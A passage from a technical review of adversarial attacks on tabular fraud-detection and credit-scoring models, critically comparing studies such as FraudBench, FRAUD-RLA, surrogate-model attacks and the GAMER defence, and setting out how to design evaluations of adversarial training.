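In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA against two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 records. On LCLD, the models' robust accuracy was 8.5% and 10.2% respectively, similar to that of the weaker ordinary networks and far below the 52.6% they report for STG.

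Djilani and colleagues tried two forms of adversarial training. The first fine-tunes the model's weights on attacked records, as is usual. The second keeps the weights fixed and gradually replaces records in the context with attacked versions. The second worked better, raising robust accuracy on LCLD from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. The attacks used to build the context had a budget of 0.3, smaller than the test budget of 0.5. They compare the result with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, but that network is probably the TabularBench version that rejects more than half of good borrowers, so the real difference may be smaller.

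An attacker with a fairly small set of labelled records can also use a foundation model as a stand-in for the lender's model, compute evasions against the stand-in, and submit them to the lender's model. Djilani and colleagues found that these evasions often transfer to random forests and boosted trees, and less often to neural networks trained for the task.

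## FraudBench: how the treatment of invalid records changes the verdict

Attacks on fraud detectors often produce impossible records, such as a loan application whose instalment doesn't match its amount. An evaluator can count these as successful attacks, discard them, or make the attack repair each record as it goes. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared these treatments on the same models and data. On LCLD, the Lending Club loan data, the attack changed the prediction for an average of only 3.7 valid records when invalid records were discarded afterwards. The average was 2,832.3 when the attack repaired its records and changed only fields that a borrower can influence.

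### Data, models and attacks

Zeng and colleagues used four public data sets. They took a tenth of each and kept a fifth of that for testing, so the test sets contain far fewer frauds than the originals.

| Data set | Records | Fraud or default | Positives in the test set (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 10 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 155 |
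| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 410 |
| LCLD, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 5,360 |

FraudBench trains three kinds of model on each data set: a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost (a popular form of boosted trees), and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from these two and a logistic regression.

FraudBench's main attack on the neural network is CAPGD, the gradient attack from the LCLD experiments above. It takes ten steps and may change each input by up to 0.1, which for a numerical field is a tenth of its standard deviation. For comparisons that include trees, FraudBench uses *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which was designed for images. It alters a random block of neighbouring inputs and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so gradient masking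 doesn't affect it.

The blocks suit image classifiers, which process neighbouring pixels together. Neighbouring columns in a fraud record may be unrelated, so Square Attack loses some of its advantage over other random searches.

### Four protocols and one repair

Zeng and colleagues call the different treatments protocols.

| Protocol | During the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ignores the domain constraints | Keeps every record |
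| B | Ignores the domain constraints | Discards invalid records |
| C1 | Repairs the record after each step | Checks whether it is valid |
| C2 | Repairs the record and freezes fields the attacker can't change | Checks whether it is valid |

The published version of CAPGD, by Simonetto and colleagues, repairs records and leaves immutable fields unchanged. Protocols A and B in effect turn those parts off, so they test a cruder attack than the published one.

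On LCLD, the repair recalculates the instalment from the amount, interest rate and term, using the instalment formula from the credit-scoring section. For example, a loan of 15,000 at 1% a month for 60 months has an instalment of 333.67. If one step of the attack lowers the amount to 14,200 and the instalment to 313.67, the correct instalment for the new amount is 315.87. Protocol C1 changes the instalment to 315.87 and continues the attack from the repaired application. Protocol B lets the attack finish, then discards the application if its instalment still differs from the correct one.

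The discrepancy is only 2.20, which would probably change the network's prediction very little. But an attack that changes the amount and the instalment separately will almost never produce values that match exactly, so the filter rejects nearly all the records it generates.

C1 applies the repair after checking the budget, so the recalculated instalment can change by slightly more than the budget allows. This is harmless because the lender would recalculate the instalment anyway.

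### Results on the undefended network

Zeng and colleagues call any changed prediction a flip. The table gives the average precision of the undefended neural network and the number of flips that came from valid records, both averaged over three training runs.

| Data set and measure | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, average precision | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
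| LCLD, valid flips | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, average precision | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| IEEE-CIS, valid flips | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov, average precision | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Sparkov, valid flips | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An evaluator who used only Protocol B would have concluded that the network was almost perfectly robust on all three data sets. On LCLD that conclusion is wrong because the network is easy to fool with valid applications, which the attack under Protocol B didn't search for.

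The average precision under Protocol B is suspiciously close to its value with no attack. Zeng and colleagues say that they calculate it on the valid records alone, but practically every attacked record on IEEE-CIS was invalid, which would have left almost nothing to score. Their software seems to restore the original record whenever the altered one breaks a rule. If so, the figure mostly measures detection on unaltered records.

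Average precision can't separate the other three protocols on LCLD because all of them reduce it to its minimum. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) proves that the lowest possible area under a precision-recall curve depends only on how common the positive class is. In the worst case, the network ranks every repaid loan as riskier than every default, and the precision at the k-th default is k / (k + N), where N is the number of repaid loans. With a fifth of loans in default, these fractions average about 0.107. The reported 0.105 is slightly lower, perhaps because of how the software calculates the area.

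The count of valid flips may overstate the number of evasions. By definition, a flip can be a default that the network now accepts or a good loan that it now rejects, and only the first is an evasion. Zeng and colleagues don't give separate counts, and their description of the attack doesn't limit it to frauds and defaults. If they also attacked legitimate records, the average precisions are lower than any fraudster could make them, since honest customers don't alter their records to look fraudulent.

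Other experiments support the main result. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), which introduced CPGD and MOEVA, found that ordinary PGD produced no valid evasions on LCLD. CPGD succeeded on 9.85% of applications and MOEVA on 97.48%.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with boosted trees that detect network intrusions. HopSkipJump, the attack that uses only a model's decisions, changed 81.8% of predictions when it ignored the rules, but some of its records had values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only be 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues repaired the records once, at the end of the attack, HopSkipJump still changed 42.9% of predictions with records that passed their checks.

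Silva and colleagues also combine their measures into a robustness score out of 100, which gives little weight to unrealistic records. In the worst case, the trees scored 73 against attacks that ignored the rules and 13 against attacks that respected them. Most of that drop comes from A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data that was included only in the second group, rather than from respecting the rules. A2PM alone produced the score of 13, and without it the same formula gives about 56.

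### Fields the fraudster can't change

On LCLD, valid flips rose from 2,071.0 under C1 to 2,832.3 under C2, even though freezing fields takes options away from the attacker and so should never help a perfect attack. The total number of flips barely changed, but a larger share of them were valid. Under C1, 73.2% of flips came from valid records, which implies a total of about 2,830. Under C2, all 2,832.3 flips were valid.

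The attack therefore fooled the network just as well with fewer fields to change. On LCLD, C1 repairs only the instalment, so its other changes can break rules such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. Freezing the fields that a borrower can't alter leaves many of those rules intact. A better C1 attack would have repaired those violations too and found at least as many valid flips as C2.

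On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields removed most of the attack's effect. By the same calculation, C1 produced about 198 flips, of which 93.7 were valid, and C2 produced 4.3. Average precision recovered from 0.079 to 0.412, close to its level with no attack.

The difference comes from who controls the informative fields. Borrowers choose the loan amount and state their own income and purpose, and the LCLD network evidently relies on such fields enough that small changes to them can fool it. Most of the IEEE-CIS record comes from the payment system. The Actuaries Institute's *Py*, a tutorial on clustering card fraud, lists 339 features engineered by the payment company Vesta, along with 14 counts and 15 time gaps. These are 368 of the 392 raw inputs.

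A record can obey every rule and still be one that a fraudster couldn't produce, because it contains someone else's payment history. A test can therefore mislead if it checks only whether records are valid or only whether an attacker can change the fields involved. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which fields an attacker can change.

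The 4.3 flips on IEEE-CIS probably understate what a fraudster could do, because the count of past payments is frozen. Fraudsters can't edit this count, but they can raise it by making more payments.

The budget also prevents the attack from changing a category. Zeng and colleagues encode a card type as a row of zeros and a single 1. The attack can move each of these inputs by at most 0.1, so the 1 can fall only to 0.9 and a 0 can rise only to 0.1. The repair then sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original card type. Yet Kireev and colleagues disguised almost every payment in the same data set by switching categories alone.

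The same limit explains the results on Sparkov. Under Protocol A, average precision fell to 0.005. When the repair restored the categories and left only small changes to fields such as the amount, average precision fell only to 0.440. Most of the drop under Protocol A had come from payments that were partly in one category and partly in another. The network may still be vulnerable to payments that switch completely from one category to another.

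### Which model looks most robust

Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on all three models under Protocols A and B. The table gives average precision on the three data sets with rules.

| Data set | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | A | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | B | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| LCLD | A | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| LCLD | B | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
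| Sparkov | A | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | B | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the ranking reverses completely, with the neural network best of the three under Protocol A and worst under Protocol B. On LCLD, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost, though only by 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost ranks first under both protocols.

A bank shouldn't choose a model from either ranking. Protocol A ranks models higher if they resist impossible records. Protocol B appears to rank them by how well they detect fraud without an attack, since the neural network's figures are within 0.003 of those it achieved with no attack. Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack under C2, which would be the useful comparison. It would be simple to add, because a random search can repair each candidate record before scoring it.

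Even under Protocol A, Square Attack may be too weak to rank the models. On the card data, it left XGBoost with an average precision of 0.774, while HopSkipJump reduced it to 0.002. But in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments, HopSkipJump was much weaker than Square Attack. The card-data comparison may be unfair, because HopSkipJump normally looks for the smallest change that alters a decision and has no fixed budget, and Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they imposed one. On LCLD, the two attacks gave nearly the same result, 0.179 and 0.185, although the HopSkipJump figure comes from a single run.

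### Adversarial training, tested with its own attack

Zeng and colleagues trained the neural network on CAPGD examples and then attacked it with CAPGD at the same budget. They used Protocol C2, except on the card data, where the columns are anonymised and there are no rules to apply. The figures are average precisions, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Data set | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Trained, attacked | Gain |
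|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.316 ± 0.004 | 0.211 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 ± 0.033 | 0.577 ± 0.052 | 0.076 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 ± 0.033 | 0.453 ± 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 ± 0.262 | 0.580 ± 0.225 | −0.018 |

Only the LCLD gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.036 on Sparkov and 0.023 on IEEE-CIS, so both gains are roughly two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs each. But the ordinary and adversarially trained networks shared the same data splits, so some of the variation may cancel out when they are compared. Publishing the gain for each split would have shown whether it does.

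The card data include too few frauds to show whether adversarial training helps. The full data set, from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), contains 492 frauds. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data to save computation and put a fifth of that in each test set, which leaves 492 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about ten frauds. Each fraud then accounts for about a tenth of average precision, so moving a single fraud from the top of the list to the bottom lowers it by about 0.1. The measured loss of 0.018 is less than a fifth of that. This is also their smallest data set, where discarding records does the most harm. Using all of it would have put about 98 frauds in each test set.

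Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting average precision with and without an attack, and the number of valid flips. For the adversarially trained networks, they report only average precision under attack. We therefore don't know directly how much the training reduced detection without an attack, or how many valid flips remain.

In the table, the adversarially trained network did better under attack on LCLD and IEEE-CIS than the ordinary network did without an attack. A sound attack can't raise average precision, so the adversarially trained network's average precision without an attack should be at least 0.316 on LCLD and 0.453 on IEEE-CIS. Taken at face value, these results mean that adversarial training also improved detection when there was no attack.

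On IEEE-CIS, the attack had lowered the ordinary network's score by only 0.021, so better resistance can explain at most 0.021 of the 0.041 gain. The rest must come from better detection when there is no attack, chance, or an attack that accidentally made some frauds easier to catch, as several attacks did against the trained detector on Taobao. On LCLD, the attack had lowered the ordinary network's score by 0.203, so resistance can explain almost the whole gain.

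Whether the LCLD network resists attacks other than CAPGD is unknown. Zeng and colleagues leave comparisons with MOEVA and CAA to future work, and they report no Square Attack results for the trained networks. In earlier results on LCLD, resistance to CAPGD did not always extend to CAA. In the 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues, the adversarially trained VIME network caught far fewer defaults under CAA than under CAPGD, while TabTransformer did almost equally well under both.

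Zeng and colleagues also don't say whether the training examples obeyed the domain constraints. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that training on unrealistic examples can protect a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. If the LCLD training used Protocol A and the test used C2, the two attacks differed in which fields they changed, which would make the result a little more convincing. Both attacks would still follow the same network's gradients, however.

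Zeng and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which clips any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean before it reaches the network. Clipping made no difference on LCLD and lowered average precision under attack from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov. An attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation will seldom trigger the clipping, but genuine frauds with unusually large amounts will, and clipping those amounts may make the frauds harder to detect.

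## Payment fraud: attackers that learn by probing, and attacks by real fraudsters

FraudBench's main attacks used a model's gradients or its fraud scores. A fraudster with a stolen card learns only whether the bank accepted a payment, and a refused payment may make the card unusable. *FRAUD-RLA* also points out that laboratory attacks usually query a model many times before submitting a disguised record, whereas every query to a bank is itself an attempted fraud.

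Fraudsters also have a different goal, which is to take as much money as possible before their cards run out. People who attack image classifiers look for the smallest change that works, because a person might notice a larger one. Bank investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so a fraudster who gets past the system has no reason to keep changes small.

Lunghi and colleagues also mention two difficulties with timing, concept drift (the gradual change in how customers and fraudsters behave) and verification latency (the delay before the bank learns which payments were fraudulent). Banks retrain their detectors to keep up with changing behavior, so a disguise that works one month may fail the next.

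### Learning from accepted and blocked payments

In the *FRAUD-RLA* attack, the fraudster can set some of a payment's features, such as the amount, and can see but not change others, such as the card's fixed details. The rest, mainly features aggregated from past payments, are hidden. The fraudster knows roughly how the bank builds its features but does not know the trained model. Lunghi's (2025) doctoral thesis on card fraud supports this assumption of limited knowledge with a model of fraudsters' behaviour based on industrial data.

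The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. The program keeps a probability distribution over the values of the fields it controls, draws a payment from it, and submits the payment. An accepted payment earns a reward of 1 and a blocked one earns 0. The program then makes the rewarded choices more likely. Trying many different kinds of payment uses up cards, but a program that settles too early on one kind may miss a better one.

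The attacks targeted random forests and neural networks, each paired with a rule that blocked payments with extreme values. The baseline attack was mimicry, which fits a statistical model to genuine payments and generates imitations from it. Mimicry had at least 1,000 genuine payments to learn from, while the learning attack had none. The table gives the share of frauds accepted, and each row shows the result for the best version of mimicry. The real payments come from the anonymised European card data that FraudBench also used.

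| Data and detector | Fields the attacker sets | Mimicry | Learning, first 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, forest | All | 86% | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Simulated payments, forest | Current payment only | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated payments, network | All | 90% | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulated payments, network | Current payment only | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
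| Real payments, forest | A quarter | 34% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real payments, network | A quarter | 26% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

These are running averages, so they understate how good the attack becomes. In the first row, 370 of the first 1,000 frauds succeeded, as did about 2,630 (88%) of the next 3,000. But 255 of the first 300 frauds failed while the attack was learning, and the attacker would have lost a card each time. Against the neural network on simulated payments, an attacker who could set only the current payment's fields lost about 60 cards in the first 300 frauds.

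The network results also suggest that the learning attack's search was incomplete. It succeeded 97% of the time when it controlled only the current payment's fields and 89% when it controlled all fields, even though controlling more fields can't lower the best possible success rate. Presumably it had more to learn in the same number of tries. On one artificial data set, it fooled a random forest 53% of the time, while mimicry succeeded 100% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the learning attack there would have greatly overstated the forest's robustness.

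Two features of the experiments make the success rates hard to apply to a bank. The attacker gets the same reward for any accepted payment, whether it is for €1 or €1,000. The data also contained as many frauds as genuine payments. On the simulated payments, the forest's precision and recall imply that it would refuse about 4% of genuine payments. A bank would probably need a higher threshold to refuse fewer, which would make evasion easier.

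The results show that the attack is a useful test of detectors under restricted access. They don't show whether adversarial training would stop the attack, because none of the detectors had been adversarially trained.

### A private copy of the detector

A fraudster who has some banking data can do most of the probing in private. Carminati and colleagues simulated this in 2020 with a surrogate model that stands in for the bank's detector. The attacker trains the surrogate on past bank transfers, tests each planned fraud on it, and submits only those it classifies as legitimate. The attacker also needs about a month of the victim's transfers, because the detector's features depend on them.

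They compared four levels of knowledge:

- A black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector and has an older data set from the same bank.
- A black-box attacker with data has the detector's training data but doesn't know its features or algorithm.
- A grey-box attacker knows how the detector computes its features but has neither its training data nor its algorithm.
- A white-box attacker knows everything, so the surrogate is an exact copy.

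The genuine transfers came from a real bank, and the researchers generated synthetic frauds with help from banking experts. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores. In the plan shown in the table, the attacker tried to make five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers, €24 million in total. The second column comes from an ordinary validation test, and the fourth is the chance that the bank notices an attack on a customer.

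| Detector | Frauds missed, no evasion attack | Frauds missed, black-box | Attacks noticed, black-box | Stolen, black-box | Stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 88% | 22% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 87% | 26% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98% | 5% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 84% | 36% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
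| BankSealer | 88.5% | 75% | 26% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

The attack clearly worked against the random forest, which missed few ordinary frauds but most of those that the surrogate had classified as legitimate. The evidence is much weaker for logistic regression and BankSealer, the system the bank used, because both missed most frauds even before the attack. Counting only the frauds that each detector caught before the attack would have separated poor detection from poor robustness.

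Partial knowledge made little difference. The random forest missed 62% of the black-box attacker's frauds, 59% when the attacker had the training data, and 65% when the attacker knew the features. All of the white-box attacker's frauds got through because an attacker with an exact copy of the detector never submits a transfer that it would flag. A better measure of the detector is the share of planned frauds that this attacker could submit, which was 32% against the random forest and 97% against logistic regression.

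For three of the six detectors, the black-box attacker stole more than the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker avoided every alarm, while the black-box attacker submitted more transfers and accepted that the bank would catch some. The formula for money stolen counts every missed transfer, even if the bank has already caught another from the same customer. A bank that froze an account at the first alarm would have lost less. The white-box attacker was trying to avoid detection rather than steal as much as possible, so the white-box losses are not the upper limit that Carminati and colleagues take them to be.

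They didn't test any defences. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, studied poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that the bank uses for retraining. Its defence, much like adversarial training, teaches the detector to recognise evasive transactions in advance, and it reduced the amount stolen by "up to 100%". That figure is the best case, and it measures resistance to poisoning rather than evasion.

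### Evasions that transfer between models

A surrogate is useful only if records that fool it also fool the bank's detector. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, reported a transfer rate of 94% on the European card data. They used FGSM to disguise fraud records, which cut a logistic regression model's recall from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 records that fooled this model, 34 also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. With so few records, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 82% to 98% for the transfer rate.

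The 94% rate is far above the 16% that Carminati and colleagues found when they transferred gradient attacks from a neural network to a random forest. The two studies used different models and features, so the rates need not agree. The attack in *Foe for Fraud* also made very large changes. It moved every input by 2.2, which in one example took an anonymised feature from −0.15 to −2.35. Changes of that size might fool a forest whatever model they came from, and Fok and colleagues report no comparison with random changes of the same size. It is also impossible to check whether a real payment could produce the altered features, because the original fields are secret.

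The attack on logistic regression was also faulty. FGSM lowers a linear model's raw score in proportion to the budget, so recall should eventually fall to zero, but it stayed at 56% as the budget rose above 2.2. Fok and colleagues interpret this as a limit on the attack's effectiveness. Some fraud scores may instead have rounded to exactly 1, leaving FGSM no gradient to follow. Whatever the cause, the 56% figure overstates the model's robustness.

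They tested no defence. If transferred attacks often succeeded against an adversarially trained detector, that would be damaging evidence, but a low success rate could mean only that the surrogate was a poor match for the detector.

### A game over which features to use

Tan and colleagues defend the detector differently, by choosing at random which features it uses. Their system, GAMER, relies more on features that are expensive to falsify. A fraudster who pays to falsify a feature wastes the money if the detector ignores it.

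Suppose falsifying a feature costs C, and adds ΔU to the fraudster's expected profit if the detector uses the feature. If the detector uses it with probability p, the expected gain is p × ΔU. Falsifying stops being profitable when this gain is no greater than C, so the detector uses the feature with probability

p = min(1, C / ΔU)

In one example, evading detection earns $50, and falsifying a feature costs $4. If the detector uses the feature, falsifying it raises the chance of evasion from 20.71% to 37.59%, which is worth $8.44. The formula gives a probability of 4 / 8.44, or about 47%. (The paper prints 45%.)

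GAMER contains two models. Completer uses every feature and is trained in the ordinary way, while Selector uses the random selection of features. If their scores differ by more than a set amount, GAMER treats this as a sign of falsification and relies on Selector, unless Completer has already flagged the payment.

For the test on real fraud, the company's security experts valued a successful evasion at $100 and put the cost of falsification at $81, $72.25 or $42.25, depending on the feature. These figures give probabilities of 81%, 72% and 42%, but Tan and colleagues used their square roots, 90%, 85% and 65%, which match a different estimate of profit from their simulations. If an evasion really earned $100, a fraudster could spend $42.25 to falsify one of the cheapest features and receive $65 on average, so the game would fail to deter the fraud.

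### A company under attack

The test used payments between businesses at a large online payment company. The paper doesn't name the company, but several of the authors work at Ant Group. The models were trained on payments from October and November 2022 and tested on payments from 28 November to 28 January 2023. Attacks intensified after 1 January and doubled the company's rate of losses that month. The company's analysts concluded that fraudsters had found weaknesses in the detector then in use and falsified transactions to exploit them.

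The paper's headline result is an average gain of 67.5% in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a chosen threshold. This gain is over Completer, GAMER's own component with ordinary training, in a day-by-day comparison. Readers could easily mistake it for the gain over adversarial training, because the abstract gives the figure alongside a claim that GAMER outperforms traditional ways of improving robustness.

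Over the whole test period, the same type of model improved by 24.7%, from 0.534 to 0.666. Tan and colleagues don't explain why the daily figure is so much higher, but averaging daily percentages could explain it. If F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.66 one day and from 0.10 to 0.30 the next, the gains are 10% and 200%, which average 105%, but average F1 over the two days rises by only 37%.

They compared GAMER with adversarial training, using the neural network TabNet. The table also includes the results of their simulated attacks on a simpler network trained on IEEE-CIS. All figures are F1 scores.

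| Defence | Recorded fraud | IEEE-CIS, no attack | IEEE-CIS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 0.830 | 0.032 |
| Training on Carlini–Wagner examples | 0.583 | 0.609 | 0.374 |
| TRADES | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.475 |
| Training on PGD examples | 0.544 | 0.601 | 0.468 |
| Training on FGSM examples | 0.516 | 0.523 | 0.032 |
| GAMER | 0.683 | 0.801 | 0.636 |

On the recorded fraud, GAMER improved F1 by 24% over the ordinary network and by 17% over the best form of adversarial training. Three of the four forms of adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training.

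The two kinds of test gave opposite results for PGD training. It raised F1 from 0.032 to 0.468 under AutoAttack, but lowered it from 0.550 to 0.544 on the recorded fraud. With no attack, it also cut F1 on IEEE-CIS from 0.830 to 0.601 (third column). The recorded data contain both ordinary and disguised fraud, so a similar loss on ordinary fraud could have cancelled out better resistance to disguised fraud. Tan and colleagues don't give separate December and January figures for the adversarially trained networks, so we can't tell from their results whether those networks resisted the January attacks better.

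The training examples were also poorly suited to payment fraud. They came from image-style attacks that could change every normalised feature by up to 50/255, regardless of what each change would cost a fraudster. Kireev and colleagues had already developed adversarial training that accounts for costs and profits, but the comparison doesn't include it. The results are evidence against this kind of adversarial training at this budget, but much weaker evidence about training on realistically disguised fraud.

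GAMER's result under AutoAttack may be too high because its random choice of features changes the score from one query to the next, which can weaken an attack. Tan and colleagues don't say whether their attacks averaged over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised image defences.

### Recorded fraud and simulated attackers

Recorded fraud comes from real people rather than a simulation, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess which fields a fraudster can change or how much money or effort a change takes. It also includes evasion tricks that a researcher might not have thought of.

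But the fraudsters who attacked in January had adapted to the company's old detector, and had no chance to study GAMER or any of the adversarially trained networks. Suppose the old detector trusted accounts more than six months old, so fraudsters bought old accounts. A new detector that ignored account age might catch nearly all their frauds until they learned what it relied on instead. Testing on recorded fraud therefore has the same limit as testing with transferred attacks. Any fraud that gets past the new detector is a real evasion, but catching the rest doesn't show that it would catch frauds adapted to it.

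The comparison with Completer may especially favour GAMER. If the old detector resembled Completer, which is plausible because Completer is an ordinary model that uses all the features, the fraudsters had in effect tuned their disguises against Completer but not against GAMER. The labels also came from users' complaints, so the test counted unreported frauds as legitimate payments.

A simulated attacker can adapt to the new detector, but the result depends on what the evaluator lets the attacker do. In the easiest artificial problem in *FRAUD-RLA*, both the learning attack and mimicry fooled a random forest only about 3% of the time when the attacker could set a quarter of the features. When the attacker could set all of them, mimicry fooled the same forest every time. The forest's apparent robustness came from the restrictions on the attacker, and would disappear if a fraudster found a way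 around them.

The same problem arises with how much the attacker is assumed to know. The random forest tested by Carminati and colleagues detected 68% of the black-box attacks and none of the white-box attacks. A bank might reasonably think an attacker is unlikely to have a perfect copy of its detector, but leaked data or help from an employee could give a fraudster a level of knowledge between black-box and white-box. Limiting a simulated attacker's powers makes the simulation more realistic only if real fraudsters have the same limits.

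Deployment is the one test in which real fraudsters can adapt to the new detector. Tan and colleagues report that introducing GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and reduced daily attack attempts by 10% to 20%, while attackers moved to other payment platforms. These figures are more informative than those Taobao published for its own deployment, but they lack dates, a comparison group and the number of frauds that got through. Attempts could have fallen for other reasons, and the drop doesn't show how often the remaining attempts succeeded.

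## How to design an evaluation that can show adversarial training failing

A test of adversarial training is useful only if it would give a different result when the training has failed. The table compares how six studies tested fraud and credit detectors after adversarial training. "Different in kind" means that at least one test attack searched in a different way from the training attack. "Retuned" means that the researchers adjusted an attack to suit the trained detector, rather than just running it again. The last row covers only the test on recorded fraud.

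| Study and detector | Training attack | Test attacks | Different in kind? | Test budget | Metric | Retuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: neural network, Taobao | IFCM | IFCM, AIS, R3 and four adapted image attacks | Yes | Up to 50 added interactions | Average precision | Not reported |
| Melo and colleagues: boosted trees, card payments | Greedy search | Greedy search | No | Up to 100 cost points | Partial AUC | Not reported |
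| Kireev and colleagues: TabNet, payments and loans | PGD on relaxed records | Greedy graph search | Yes | Money, fixed or tied to the gain | Attack success and profit | Not reported |
| Simonetto and colleagues: five neural networks, loans | PGD | CAPGD and MOEVA | Yes | L2 distance of 0.5 | Robust accuracy | No |
| Zeng and colleagues: neural network, payments and loans | CAPGD | CAPGD | No | 0.1 per input | Average precision | Not reported |
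| Tan and colleagues: TabNet, business payments | Four image-style methods | Recorded fraud | Yes | None | F1 | No |

Four of the six used a test attack of a different kind from the training attack, but none reports retuning an attack for the trained detector. Simonetto and colleagues kept every attack at the settings its inventors recommended. For the attacks they borrowed from image recognition, Guo and colleagues used the settings that worked best in their tests, but they don't say which detector they tuned them on.

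Retuning an attack to fit each defence can greatly change the result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. Better attacks, using only well-known tools, substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

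### Fixing the attacker's powers in advance

Before running any attack, the evaluator should write down which fields the fraudster can change, what each change costs, which domain constraints apply, and how much the fraudster can spend. Someone who chose these after seeing the results could make adversarial training look good or bad. For example, the measured benefit of the training on Taobao's detector was about four times as large at a budget of 30 added interactions as at 10.

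Money or effort is a better unit for the attacker's budget than distance. Zeng and colleagues describe their limit of 0.1 per input as a stress test and say future work should base budgets on the attacker's costs and profits.

The plan should also define failure, because without a minimum gain, almost any improvement could be counted as success. A bank might decide, for example, that adversarial training has failed if it adds less than five percentage points to the share of disguised frauds the detector catches.

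The plan should leave the choice of attack methods open, however. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and concluded that evaluators can't automate adaptive attacks. An evaluator tied to a fixed list couldn't follow up a weakness discovered during testing. Leaving the choice open can't create false evasions, because a record that could exist and gets past the detector within the agreed budget is an evasion however the evaluator found it. The plan can still set a minimum list of attacks and a limit on computing time, the same for both detectors.

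### A matched ordinary detector

The ordinary detector should be trained without attacked examples but otherwise match the adversarially trained one, with the same architecture, the same data and equally careful tuning. Evaluators should also check the balance between fraud and legitimate records, because adding disguised copies can make fraud count for more in training, which alone can make a detector flag more records. Guo and colleagues avoided this by splitting each fraud's weight between the original and its disguised copy.

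The two detectors then need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate on unaltered data. At a threshold of 0.80, for example, the ordinary detector might flag 1% of legitimate payments and the adversarially trained one 3%. A comparison at 0.80 would credit adversarial training with catching frauds that the ordinary detector could also catch if the bank accepted three times as many false alarms. The evaluator should set both thresholds on validation data and keep them fixed during the attacks. Since only frauds change under attack, the false-positive rates stay matched.

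Even at matched thresholds, attack success rates can mislead because the detectors may catch different numbers of frauds before any attack. Here is a made-up case with 100 frauds.

| | Ordinary detector | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught before the attack | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, frauds that evade under attack | 40 | 15 |
| Success rate of the attack | 50% | 25% |
| Frauds still caught under attack | 40 | 45 |

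Adversarial training halved the attack's success rate, but the bank now catches only five more disguised frauds and misses 20 more undisguised ones. The evaluator should report the share of all frauds still caught alongside the success rate.

### Held-out attacks and fresh runs

The evaluation should include at least one search-based attack and one optimisation-based attack that were not used in training. The two kinds tend to fail for different reasons, so if the trained detector resists both, a weakness shared by the attacks is less likely to explain the result.

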